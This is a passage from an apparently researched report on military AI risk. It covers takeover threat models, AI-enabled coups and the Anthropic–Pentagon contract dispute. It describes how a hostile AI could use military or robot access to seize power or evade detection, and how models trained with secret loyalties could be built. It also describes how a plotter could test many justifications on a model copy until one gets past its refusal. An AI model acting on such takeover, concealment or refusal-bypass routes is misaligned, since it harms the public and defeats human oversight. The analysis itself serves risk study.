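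A misaligned system might not need military access to do serious harm, because it could use civilian robots. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI or a foreign state. The world already has far more self-operating cars, drones and household robots than the US government has civilian and military staff. In one of the paper's examples, civilian robots attack the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, which could disrupt a third of the country's container shipping. However, these robots carry explosives that somebody would have to obtain first, whereas a military drone may already be armed.

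Others in the online exchange replied that every extra obstacle helps, and that a hijacked nuclear submarine is a much bigger problem than a hijacked cargo ship. They doubted that armies would always choose the more controllable system if a less controllable one fought better. They also feared that models trained for war would lack the moral limits that companies try to build into their chatbots.

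The two sides are partly talking about AIs of different strength. Suppose an AI without military access needs to complete six difficult steps to seize power, such as getting money, finding helpers and acquiring weapons, and that access removes three of them. If the steps are independent and equally hard, the AI's chance of completing all the steps it faces is as follows.

| Chance of success at each step | Without access (six steps) | With access (three steps) |
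|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.07% | 2.7% |
| 70% | 12% | 34% |
| 99% | 94% | 97% |

Military access makes almost no difference to the strongest AI, which would probably win anyway. It makes the weakest AI nearly 40 times as likely to succeed, and it adds most to the total danger for the AI in the middle row. The sceptics are therefore right about a superintelligence, but the first hostile AIs may be much weaker than that. Armed forces also have the best chance of defeating a weak AI, and they give up that advantage, their main one, if they give it access.

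Fewer steps also give investigators fewer opportunities to catch the AI. If they had a 20% chance of noticing each step, an AI that needed six steps would go unnoticed 26% of the time (0.8⁶), and one that needed three would go unnoticed 51% of the time.

Access could also protect an AI after people discovered it. Holden Karnofsky's argument that AIs could defeat humanity requires them to acquire a safe headquarters, and a military AI might already run in one. A reader of *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* suggested that AIs would control resources directly once they had enough military power on their side to stop anyone from taking those resources away. Until then, a court order and a few police officers might be enough to take them.

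The armed forces want obedient AI, but they buy most of their models from companies that cannot yet guarantee that their models have the aims they intended. Requiring a human to approve each action may not help much. A commenter on *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk* objected that little changes if someone in an office presses "confirm" every time without understanding the decision.

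### What limits an AI's access now

Armed forces keep their most secret networks separate from the public internet, which makes it harder for a rogue AI to get in or for a misaligned AI already inside to copy itself out. But the separation can fail, as it did in 2008, when a worm on a flash drive got into classified American military networks. The Pentagon took about 14 months to remove it. Separation also doesn't keep out an AI that the forces install themselves, and the Pentagon is now installing AI on these networks.

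Manual methods let a force keep working after it switches an AI off. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the 2000s and brought it back in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable satellite navigation. Old equipment can also give some protection by accident. Until 2019, a system that handled orders to American nuclear forces stored data on eight-inch floppy disks. But manual methods work only if people keep practising them. In AI 2027, officials rely on Agent-5 so heavily that losing it would feel as disabling as working without a laptop. Staff who relied on an AI that much would hesitate to switch it off if they only suspected it of being misaligned.

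The most direct protection is to limit what each system may do. Stix and colleagues class military uses as high-stakes and recommend the principle of least privilege, giving an AI only the permissions its task requires. They also want developers and users to consider everything a new tool would let the AI do. They warn that a future AI might talk poorly informed users into giving it more permissions.

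Agents make such limits harder to set because they combine tools. A reviewer can check ten tools one by one, but an agent that uses three in a row has 1,000 possible sequences (10 × 10 × 10). Permissions to read stock levels, change delivery addresses and approve orders may each look harmless, but together they let an agent redirect an army's fuel. With hundreds of thousands of agents in the Pentagon, nobody could review every combination by hand.

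Stix and colleagues think society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough access to cause a loss of control once something goes wrong. An ordinary malfunction could be the trigger, so the danger would remain even if researchers learned to align AI perfectly. Limiting access is therefore worthwhile even if commanders doubt that an AI would ever turn against them.

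### Many users of the same model

An armed force that buys AI from several companies avoids relying on a single model that may be faulty. Suppose each company's model has a 10% chance of a dangerous hidden fault. A force that uses one model everywhere has a 10% chance that all its AI is faulty. If it uses five models whose faults are independent, the chance that all are faulty falls to one in 100,000 (0.1⁵), but the chance that at least one is faulty rises to 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). Variety therefore helps only if no single system has enough access to cause a disaster and the others can take over its work.

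In practice the faults would be correlated. AI companies train their models on much of the same text with similar methods, so several models may share a weakness. A commercial model also has the same faults wherever it runs. If a model became misaligned during training, the problem could appear at the same time in software used by an army's planners, the power company that supplies its bases and the firm that makes its ammunition.

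Several AI suppliers may also depend on the same data centres. In December 2022, the Pentagon divided a cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. An armed force could buy AI from eight companies and still run most of it in the data centres of two or three. A mistake in shared software can spread quickly. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world.

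Armed forces could also be less able to stop a rogue AI if they rely on the same model. In the earlier example, forces with more AI stopped 30% of hostile systems, and total risk was 12%. Suppose that half of all hostile AIs would be copies of the model the forces relied on, and that the forces could stop only 10% of those. Their overall success rate would fall to 20%, and total risk would rise to 13%. A cyber command that might have to fight a rogue AI therefore needs to be able to operate with a different company's model, or with none.

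## Soldiers as a check on those who would seize power

Armed forces can also protect people by disobeying. Anyone who wants to take over a country illegally needs soldiers to occupy buildings, arrest opponents and perhaps fire on crowds, and those soldiers can refuse. In the earlier formula, their refusal lowers m, which includes the risk of a coup. This protection would weaken if machines did the soldiers' work.

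### When soldiers have refused

On 19 August 1991, eight senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, announced that they were taking power. They confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home in Crimea and sent hundreds of tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, held out in the parliament building, surrounded by thousands of supporters. The plotters planned to storm it with paratroopers and the KGB's Alpha special forces unit, but Alpha's officers expected a massacre and refused to go in. The defence minister withdrew the troops on 21 August, and the coup collapsed.

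The plotters commanded nearly all the country's armed forces and still lost, partly because they hesitated. Accounts differ over whether anyone gave a final order to attack. Two years later, Yeltsin sent the army against the same building, where his opponents in parliament had barricaded themselves. His defence minister asked for the order in writing, and then tanks shelled the building. More than 100 people died in the fighting in Moscow.

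In Beijing in May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Group Army against protesters occupying Tiananmen Square. A court martial sentenced him to five years in prison. His refusal made little difference because his superiors could replace him, and his troops went in under other officers. Crowds had peacefully blocked the first units that tried to reach the square, so China's leaders brought in many more from other parts of the country. On the night of 3 June, soldiers shot their way into the centre of the city, killing hundreds of people and perhaps thousands.

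A more recent case comes from South Korea, a democracy. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Some of the soldiers moved slowly, and a colonel told reinforcements not to cross the bridge that led there. The 190 legislators who got inside voted to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it before dawn.

Research on coups suggests that conscience only partly explains how soldiers respond to them. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that officers mostly try to join the side they expect to win, because they dread fighting other parts of their own army. Plotters therefore try to look as if they have already won. In August 1991, Soviet television news showed Yeltsin defying the plotters from the top of a tank, so officers elsewhere could see that the outcome was still open.

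In *Defect or Defend* (2015), Terence Lee compared Asian armies and found that generals were more likely to abandon a ruler who promoted only his favourites. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns against governments and occupiers and found that campaigns succeeded much more often when security forces changed sides. Some of those soldiers probably changed sides because the campaign was already winning, so the figures overstate how much their defection achieved.

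Rulers can also choose soldiers who are unlikely to sympathise with the crowd. In 2011, Bahrain's Sunni monarchy put down mostly Shia protesters with largely Sunni forces, many of them recruited abroad, and called in Saudi troops. A robot that obeyed only the ruler would be the extreme case of such a soldier.

### Replacing the soldiers

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines what would happen if AI could replace soldiers and officials, and identifies three risk factors. It considers AI that is better than the best human experts at planning, hacking and weapons design, and that can control robots able to do everything a soldier does.

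Military AI could be openly loyal to particular leaders. Suppose an army rushes to buy robot soldiers because it fears a rival, and the head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which takes priority when the two conflict. The robots might then carry out an illegal order that human soldiers would have refused.

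AI could also have secret loyalties. A company's chief executive might tell the AI systems that do its research to make the next generation loyal to him, and each generation could pass that loyalty on to the next. Years later, an army might buy one of these systems. Researchers have already trained models to hide their aims until a particular signal appears, but this deception is crude, and creating it takes so much technical work that colleagues would probably notice. Outsiders might struggle to detect a more sophisticated version if the company's AI was much better than theirs.

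The last risk factor is exclusive access, when only a few people can use the most capable AI. Forethought calculates that by 2030 one AI project could run 1 to 10 billion copies of a system equal to a human worker. If each worked five times as many hours as a person, the copies would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. This assumes that AI becomes as efficient as the human brain, which may not happen. Someone with exclusive access could design weapons or plan a political campaign without telling anyone who might object.

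AI could lead to a military coup in four ways. The army's AI might obey one leader, or secretly serve its developer. Someone with far better hacking tools than anyone else might take over the army's machines. Or a small group might secretly build its own army, which could happen even if the state's forces don't use AI.

This technology doesn't exist yet, and no army has come close to replacing its infantry with robots. But a plotter would not need to replace all the infantry, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the other forces stayed out. In 1969, Muammar Gaddafi and about 70 other soldiers, many from the signals corps, overthrew Libya's king within hours and with almost no fighting.

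Suppose a plot needs the help of 20 commanders, each of whom has a 30% chance of refusing and exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 agree is

0.7²⁰ ≈ 0.08%.

Suppose a plotter needs the commanders of all 20 units to obey him, and each has an independent 70% chance of doing so. His chance of success is about 0.08% (0.7²⁰). If robots that obeyed him replaced 17 of the units, he would need only three commanders, and his chance would rise to 34% (0.7³). Real commanders watch each other, so their decisions are not independent. That can help a plotter, because several officers may give in together once they think the others have.

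The remaining human units could still fight back, but Singh's work suggests that many of their officers would first wait to see who was winning. If robots took the capital in an hour, the coup might succeed before those officers chose a side. The technicians who charge and repair the robots could also refuse to work, though perhaps only after the coup had succeeded.

### Safeguards and what is wrong with them

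Forethought recommends that developers train AI to obey the law and to refuse to help with coups, and that they let outside experts check models for secret loyalties. It also recommends that companies protect their systems against tampering, even by their own executives, and share their best AI with several independent groups so that no small group has sole access. It says governments should buy military AI from several suppliers, avoid putting all advanced AI development into one project, and ensure that nobody directs enough military AI to stage a coup.

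Dividing an army's robots among several suppliers may not prevent a coup, because a coup may need only a few battalions. If five companies each supplied a fifth of the robots, any one of them might still control more than that. The division protects a country only if the other robots would fight the rebels, and somebody would have to order them to do so. Sharing powerful AI more widely also adds risk, since each additional group could misuse it.

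The rule that no one should control too much of the armed forces conflicts with how countries run them. The American constitution makes the president commander of all of them. Congress could require a second official to approve the use of robots inside the country, but a president might call that unconstitutional or ignore it. Forethought acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards. It hopes leaders will agree to them early, before they know who would benefit from a coup.

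Armies have also carried out many coups, which weakens the case for relying on them to prevent one. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts by soldiers and other insiders between 1950 and 2010, and about half succeeded. In Myanmar in 2021, the army overthrew the elected government, and most soldiers followed their generals. Machines that obeyed the law might have stopped the coup. An elected president who feared his generals would therefore have a legitimate reason to want robots that answered to him, but a would-be dictator would want them too.

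Whether refusing orders protects democracy depends on which orders soldiers refuse, and they sometimes disobey legitimate governments too. In March 1914, dozens of British cavalry officers at the Curragh camp in Ireland said they would leave the army rather than impose Irish self-government on its opponents in Ulster. Parliament was about to approve self-government, so the officers were obstructing an elected majority.

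### Teaching a model which orders to refuse

If machines carry out orders in place of soldiers, an AI model could refuse illegal ones. American soldiers must presume that an order is lawful unless it is plainly illegal, such as an order to commit a crime. A developer could train a model to follow a similar rule.

Some companies have begun to instruct their general models to refuse to help with abuses of power. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models compares Claude with a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. It says Claude should not help anyone seize power illegitimately, including Anthropic itself, though the company says the document does not fully fit some of its specialised models. OpenAI's Model Spec says its models should never help with war crimes, persecution or mass surveillance. Both documents describe what the companies want, and a model might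 still behave differently in a crisis.

A model has one advantage over a soldier, because testers can present it with thousands of illegal orders before the army uses it. But a plotter could test it too. Suppose it refuses an illegal order 99% of the time, and the plotter tries 100 different justifications on a private copy. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

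Someone trying to seize power could try different justifications on copies of a robot soldier until one worked. He could then give that justification to every robot in the army, and they would probably all accept it. Xu's superiors in 1989 had no copies of him to practice on.

Soldiers outside a parliament can also see whom they are about to shoot. A model may receive only a map, a list of targets and a claim that the people inside are terrorists. Or it might receive just one harmless-looking part of the plan, such as finding the quickest route between two barracks. In a constitutional crisis, when a president and a court each claim the law is on their side, the model has to decide which claim to accept.

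Mistaken refusals can be dangerous. A missile-defence system that stopped to consider whether an order was legal could get a ship's crew killed. A model that judges its commanders' orders is also harder to correct if its own aims go wrong. The safest design would probably have the model refuse orders only in a few extreme cases, such as an attack on the country's own legislature, and leave everything else to human officers.

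### What Anthropic would not permit

The supplier can also refuse to sell a model for certain uses, as Anthropic tried to do with the Pentagon in 2026. The fullest public account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they had always excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon accepted these exclusions at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after an 18-month review, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

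That autumn, the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, where a mistake could be very serious. His objection to mass surveillance was partly that AI makes possible kinds of monitoring that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote existing laws. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

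In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include the words "any lawful use". The Pentagon also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's part in a military operation. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), press reports in the court record identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the operation.

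Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept "all lawful uses". He threatened to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk if Amodei refused, a label Congress created to guard against sabotage. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. Judge Lin pointed out that Hegseth was treating the company as a danger in the first threat and as essential to national security in the second.

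Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. He signed formal designations on 3 March. The following morning, his under secretary Emil Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

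### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to challenge him in two courts.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court, California | Temporarily blocked the measures before it |
| 8 April | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. | Refused to suspend the other designation |
| 27 August | Federal district court, California | Ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims |
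| 25 September | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. | Upheld the other designation by two votes to one |

The law in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Judge Lin found no sign that Anthropic would do that. The Pentagon had claimed that the company might disable or alter Claude during a war, but Anthropic showed that it cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has it, and the government offered no evidence against this. Lin concluded that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising the government. She added that the Pentagon was free to buy its AI from someone else.

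The Washington case involved the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which refers to "any person" rather than an adversary. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority used this difference to distinguish the California ruling without rejecting it. Judge Gregory Katsas held that a supplier can be a risk without bad motives. RedState quotes his view that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude by training it to refuse some tasks, even if it does so "with noble intentions".

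Katsas also rejected the claim of retaliation. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces his argument. He argued that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, that the Pentagon had kept giving it work, and that the Pentagon acted only when Anthropic turned down the contract term.

The evidence that Claude might fail in battle was thin. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says the majority relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency and on the dispute over the military operation. The California order identifies the agency as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and says Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds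 Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority still thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system might "fail to engage". Judges usually defer to the government on national security, and the country was at war with Iran when Hegseth made his decision.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product.

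On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later the court had not decided, and Morse thought it would probably agree to the rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Meanwhile the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. In September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

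The Washington ruling could discourage American companies from adopting one of Forethought's main safeguards. The majority considered what a supplier does to its model but not its reasons, so if a company trained a military model to refuse orders to attack Congress, a future secretary might call that manipulation. However, the Pentagon objected to losing uses it considered lawful, and it would be embarrassed to complain about a model that refused only obvious crimes.

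### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's best argument is that voters can remove a president and Congress can pass laws and cut budgets, but nobody elected Amodei. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Michael said after the September ruling that no private company would now "insert their opinions in the chain of command". A commander who relies on several suppliers could also face different rules from each, and find out during an operation that one supplier's rules forbid what he needs to do.

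Thayer (2026) makes a more moderate version of the case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses of it.

Anthropic replied that it agreed about who makes military decisions. Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular operation, and presented its limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance as advice from the people who knew best how Claude fails. That argument is stronger for autonomous weapons than for surveillance, where his objection was partly political. Michael also claimed that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions if the Pentagon called to ask for them. That arrangement would have given the company something close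 to the veto Hegseth described, at least for those two uses.

Accountability through elections is also weakest when someone is trying to seize power. A limit of "all lawful uses" is less firm than it sounds, because in practice the government's own lawyers decide what is lawful long before a court does. The law also permits a good deal, and Directive 3000.09 does not ban autonomous weapons. ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil-liberties groups, told the appeals court that existing law does not adequately protect people in the United States from AI surveillance. Both of Anthropic's exclusions bear on coups, because autonomous weapons can replace soldiers who might refuse orders, and mass surveillance can identify people who would organise resistance.

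Much of the dispute was over how far the government could go in responding to a refusal. If it had only cancelled Anthropic's contracts, both sides could have kept their principles. Barring contractors from all business with Anthropic showed every other supplier that it might be punished the same way for refusing.

### What the other companies accepted

When a supplier refuses, the government can give the work to someone else, as it could when Xu Qinxian refused in Beijing, though far less was at stake in Anthropic's case. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Hegseth's January order would require the Pentagon's agreements with eight companies for its classified networks to allow any lawful use.

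OpenAI says it kept similar limits anyway. In principles published in July and quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the company says its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions.

How much these limits add depends on their wording. The contract language that OpenAI released soon after signing let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, but barred them from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. If the Pentagon loosened its policy, a limit worded this way would loosen too. According to Judge Lin's order, Amodei told his staff in a leaked memo that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge of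 a competitor.

Refusal would be more effective if many suppliers refused together, just as the reluctance of many officers saved Yeltsin in 1991. There was some support for this inside the companies. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic from employees of OpenAI and Google, and another from retired senior officers and former heads of the armed services. But OpenAI and Google had strong commercial reasons to take the contracts.

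Congress could settle much of the argument by writing the two limits into law. The Pentagon could then insist on "all lawful uses" without getting autonomous killing or mass surveillance, and elected politicians would have made the decision. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses of AI. A president planning a coup would break such a law, but the law would give soldiers, suppliers and perhaps models a clear reason to refuse him.

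## Whether military competition makes AI more dangerous

The six-page strategy that requires every Pentagon AI contract to allow "any lawful use" calls military AI a race five times. Officials who believe they are in a race may accept risks they would otherwise refuse, and so may their rivals. This adds danger mainly by raising p, the chance in the earlier formula that a hostile AI appears.

### The security dilemma

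A *security dilemma* arises when one state's measures for its own safety make other states feel less safe, so that they arm in turn, even if none of them wants a war. If the United States builds AI that can find Chinese submarines, perhaps only to protect its aircraft carriers, China has to worry that its nuclear deterrent is vulnerable. It may respond by building more missiles or faster AI, which American officials will then cite as proof that the United States needed its submarine-finding AI.

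The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. AI systems are often hard to classify as one or the other. Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race*, which draws on New York Times reporting, reports that the National Security Agency has been testing Mythos, an Anthropic system that finds weaknesses in software. The agency uses it to test American military networks and to look for ways into networks in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. A Chinese official who knew only that the agency had Mythos could not tell how much of the work was defensive.

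People who favour racing often describe the choice as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this, partly because a state that races makes its opponents more likely to race. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe is 20% if both countries race, 10% if only one does and 5% if neither does. If China has a 40% chance of racing whatever the United States does, an American decision to race raises the risk from 7% to 14%. If that decision also raises the chance that China races to 90%, the risk is 19%. American leaders might still prefer that risk to falling behind, but they should count the extra five points from China's response as a result of their own decision.

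### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety teams would give up in a race to build the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

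A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. Another variable, µ, is how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When µ is small, the teams are nearly equal and cutting a few corners can decide the race.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. This is less strange than it sounds, because AI developers know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is. Suppose every team has chosen safety s, and one of them considers lowering its own by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and beating a rival is worth s × e to it. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and those wins are now more likely to end in disaster, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting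 corners when the gain equals the cost:

se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en).

The chance of disaster is therefore

1 − µ/(en),

or zero if µ is at least en. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. If enmity falls to 0.5, both teams choose complete safety.

Knowing more makes the teams behave worse. If each team knows its own capability but not the others', the chance of disaster is

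1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1))

as long as µ is less than en − e + 1. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to make up for it.

If everyone knows everything, the leader needs only enough speed to make it pointless for the second team to undercut it. Its safety is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The lead is 0.3, so with e = 1 the leader chooses s = 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. With e = 0.5 it chooses 0.6, and the chance falls to 40%. Averaging over all the leads that chance could produce gives

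1 − µ/(e(n + 1))

when µ is no larger than e, and a longer formula when it is larger.

This table uses the paper's formulas with µ = 1.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

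More enmity never makes the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With the importance of skill at µ = 5 and enmity at e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one.

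The result about information counts against the hope that better intelligence will calm a race. In her chapter of the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues almost the opposite of that result. She thinks the main danger is a long period in which states are unsure what their rivals can do and may miscalculate, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage replies in the next chapter that speed itself leads companies and countries to neglect safety. Kreps is mostly worried about wars that begin by mistake, while the model is about accidents with the AI itself, so the same intelligence could make a war less likely and an accident more likely.

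### Where the model fits armed forces badly

The model's percentages are not forecasts, and several of its assumptions fit armies less well than they fit companies racing to invent something. In the model, the race has one finish line and one winner. Armed forces put hundreds of systems into use over many years, and a country that is second to field a drone swarm can recover from the disadvantage. The model fits military competition best if superintelligence would give its first owner lasting dominance.

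It also treats safety purely as a disadvantage. Department of War officials want their weapons to work (Department of War, 2026), and a drone that attacks its own side loses battles. Commanders therefore have a selfish reason to insist on precautions that make a system more reliable. They have less reason to fund precautions against rare failures that would show up only after the war or would mostly hurt other people.

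*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model gives every competitor the same payoff of zero after a disaster. But many military accidents would mostly harm the force that caused them, which should make that force more careful than the model predicts. A false alarm that led to a strike on another country would mostly harm that country, which should make the force less careful than the model predicts.

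Enmity between armed forces can also exceed the model's maximum. Armstrong and his co-authors leave out the case where a team would rather see a disaster than a rival's victory, but some leaders have preferred disaster to being conquered. The first formula still works if enmity (e) is 2, and with two teams it gives a 75% chance of disaster.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a different model to show how even a grave shared danger can fail to make competitors wait. Normally, the worse a mistake would be, the more a player gains by waiting. But if the winner gets a large advantage, fear of coming second can cancel this effect, and the players deploy early as if the shared risk did not exist. A general who expects the enemy to launch an unsafe system next month may see little point in holding back his own.

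### Speed and alignment at the Pentagon

Parts of the AI Acceleration Strategy, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026, read like advice to a team in the model. The strategy tells officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Under the heading "Speed Wins", it orders the Pentagon's AI office to measure how quickly its main projects put AI into use and report the results monthly. It also orders officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war", and sets up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not written into law.

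The strategy puts speed first whatever it means by "alignment", a word it never defines. In Pentagon memos the word often means agreement between offices, and this one uses "aligns" in that sense elsewhere. *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth jabs Anthropic over safety policies* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that AI safety advocates, including some at Anthropic, took the sentence to be about whether AI does what people intend.

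The strategy lists testing among the areas where officials must remove "blockers". Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth as saying that such barriers are now "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". He had already halved the Pentagon's independent testing office, though he may have wanted tests to be quicker rather than skipped.

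This is strong evidence that the Pentagon believes it is racing, but weaker evidence about p, because the Pentagon buys its chatbots rather than training them. Careless adoption mainly raises m, the danger from the forces' own AI. It could also raise p if companies rushed their models to win contracts, and the strategy makes rapid delivery a "primary procurement criterion".

The Pentagon's push to accelerate AI predates this administration. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) counts the new strategy as the Pentagon's third of its kind in four years. The push also continued after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development in September 2026 and the heads of OpenAI and xAI backed him. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink replied that this was a race the United States must not lose, according to the Hungarian newspaper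 Népszava, which cites Politico. He said winning it was probably one of the country's most important tasks, for its economy as well as its defence. Népszava also reports that Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that a runaway AI could damage the Pentagon's systems like anyone else's.

ExecutiveGov's *Troy Meink on Air Force's Crewed-Uncrewed Force Design* describes Meink's plans for at least 500 uncrewed Collaborative Combat Aircraft by 2032, which would take over many missions from crewed fighters, and 500 cheaper uncrewed aircraft of another type. Special operations forces would also be able to use thousands of autonomous weapons that destroy themselves when they strike.

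On 23 September, hours before Xi Jinping arrived in the United States, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, called a slowdown "unilateral disarmament", MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* reports. The phrase applies only to a country that stops alone. Senator Bernie Sanders, who introduced a bill that day to pause advanced AI development, had asked Trump and Xi to negotiate a joint pause.

### What China says and does

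Chinese leaders also talk about AI as a contest. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes Xi's 2018 instruction to "occupy the high ground" in critical AI technologies. In April 2025, Xi called AI a strategic technology but warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges". China's ambassador told the UN Security Council in 2023 that states should oppose the use of AI to seek military hegemony, and complained that "a certain developed country" obstructed others' progress.

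China has loosened some of its AI rules, but less than talk of an AI race suggests. A draft regulation would have required every chatbot or similar product to be licensed in advance. The final version of July 2023 dropped that requirement but kept security assessments and strict control of political content. These rules mostly govern what the public can read, so they are poor evidence of how carefully the People's Liberation Army tests its weapons. Abiri also notes that outsiders have to guess at Beijing's motives from its public messages.

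*The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, in The Cipher Brief, reports that American intelligence agencies concluded in March 2026 that China aims to replace the United States as the world's AI leader by 2030. This is one rival's assessment of the other. The article also mentions estimates that openly available Chinese models trail the best American ones by three to seven months, and says that armed forces take years to turn a model into an advantage in battle. It concludes that the faster military will win. But if an army needs three years to absorb a model, two more months of testing would lengthen the process by only about 6%.

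### The sceptics

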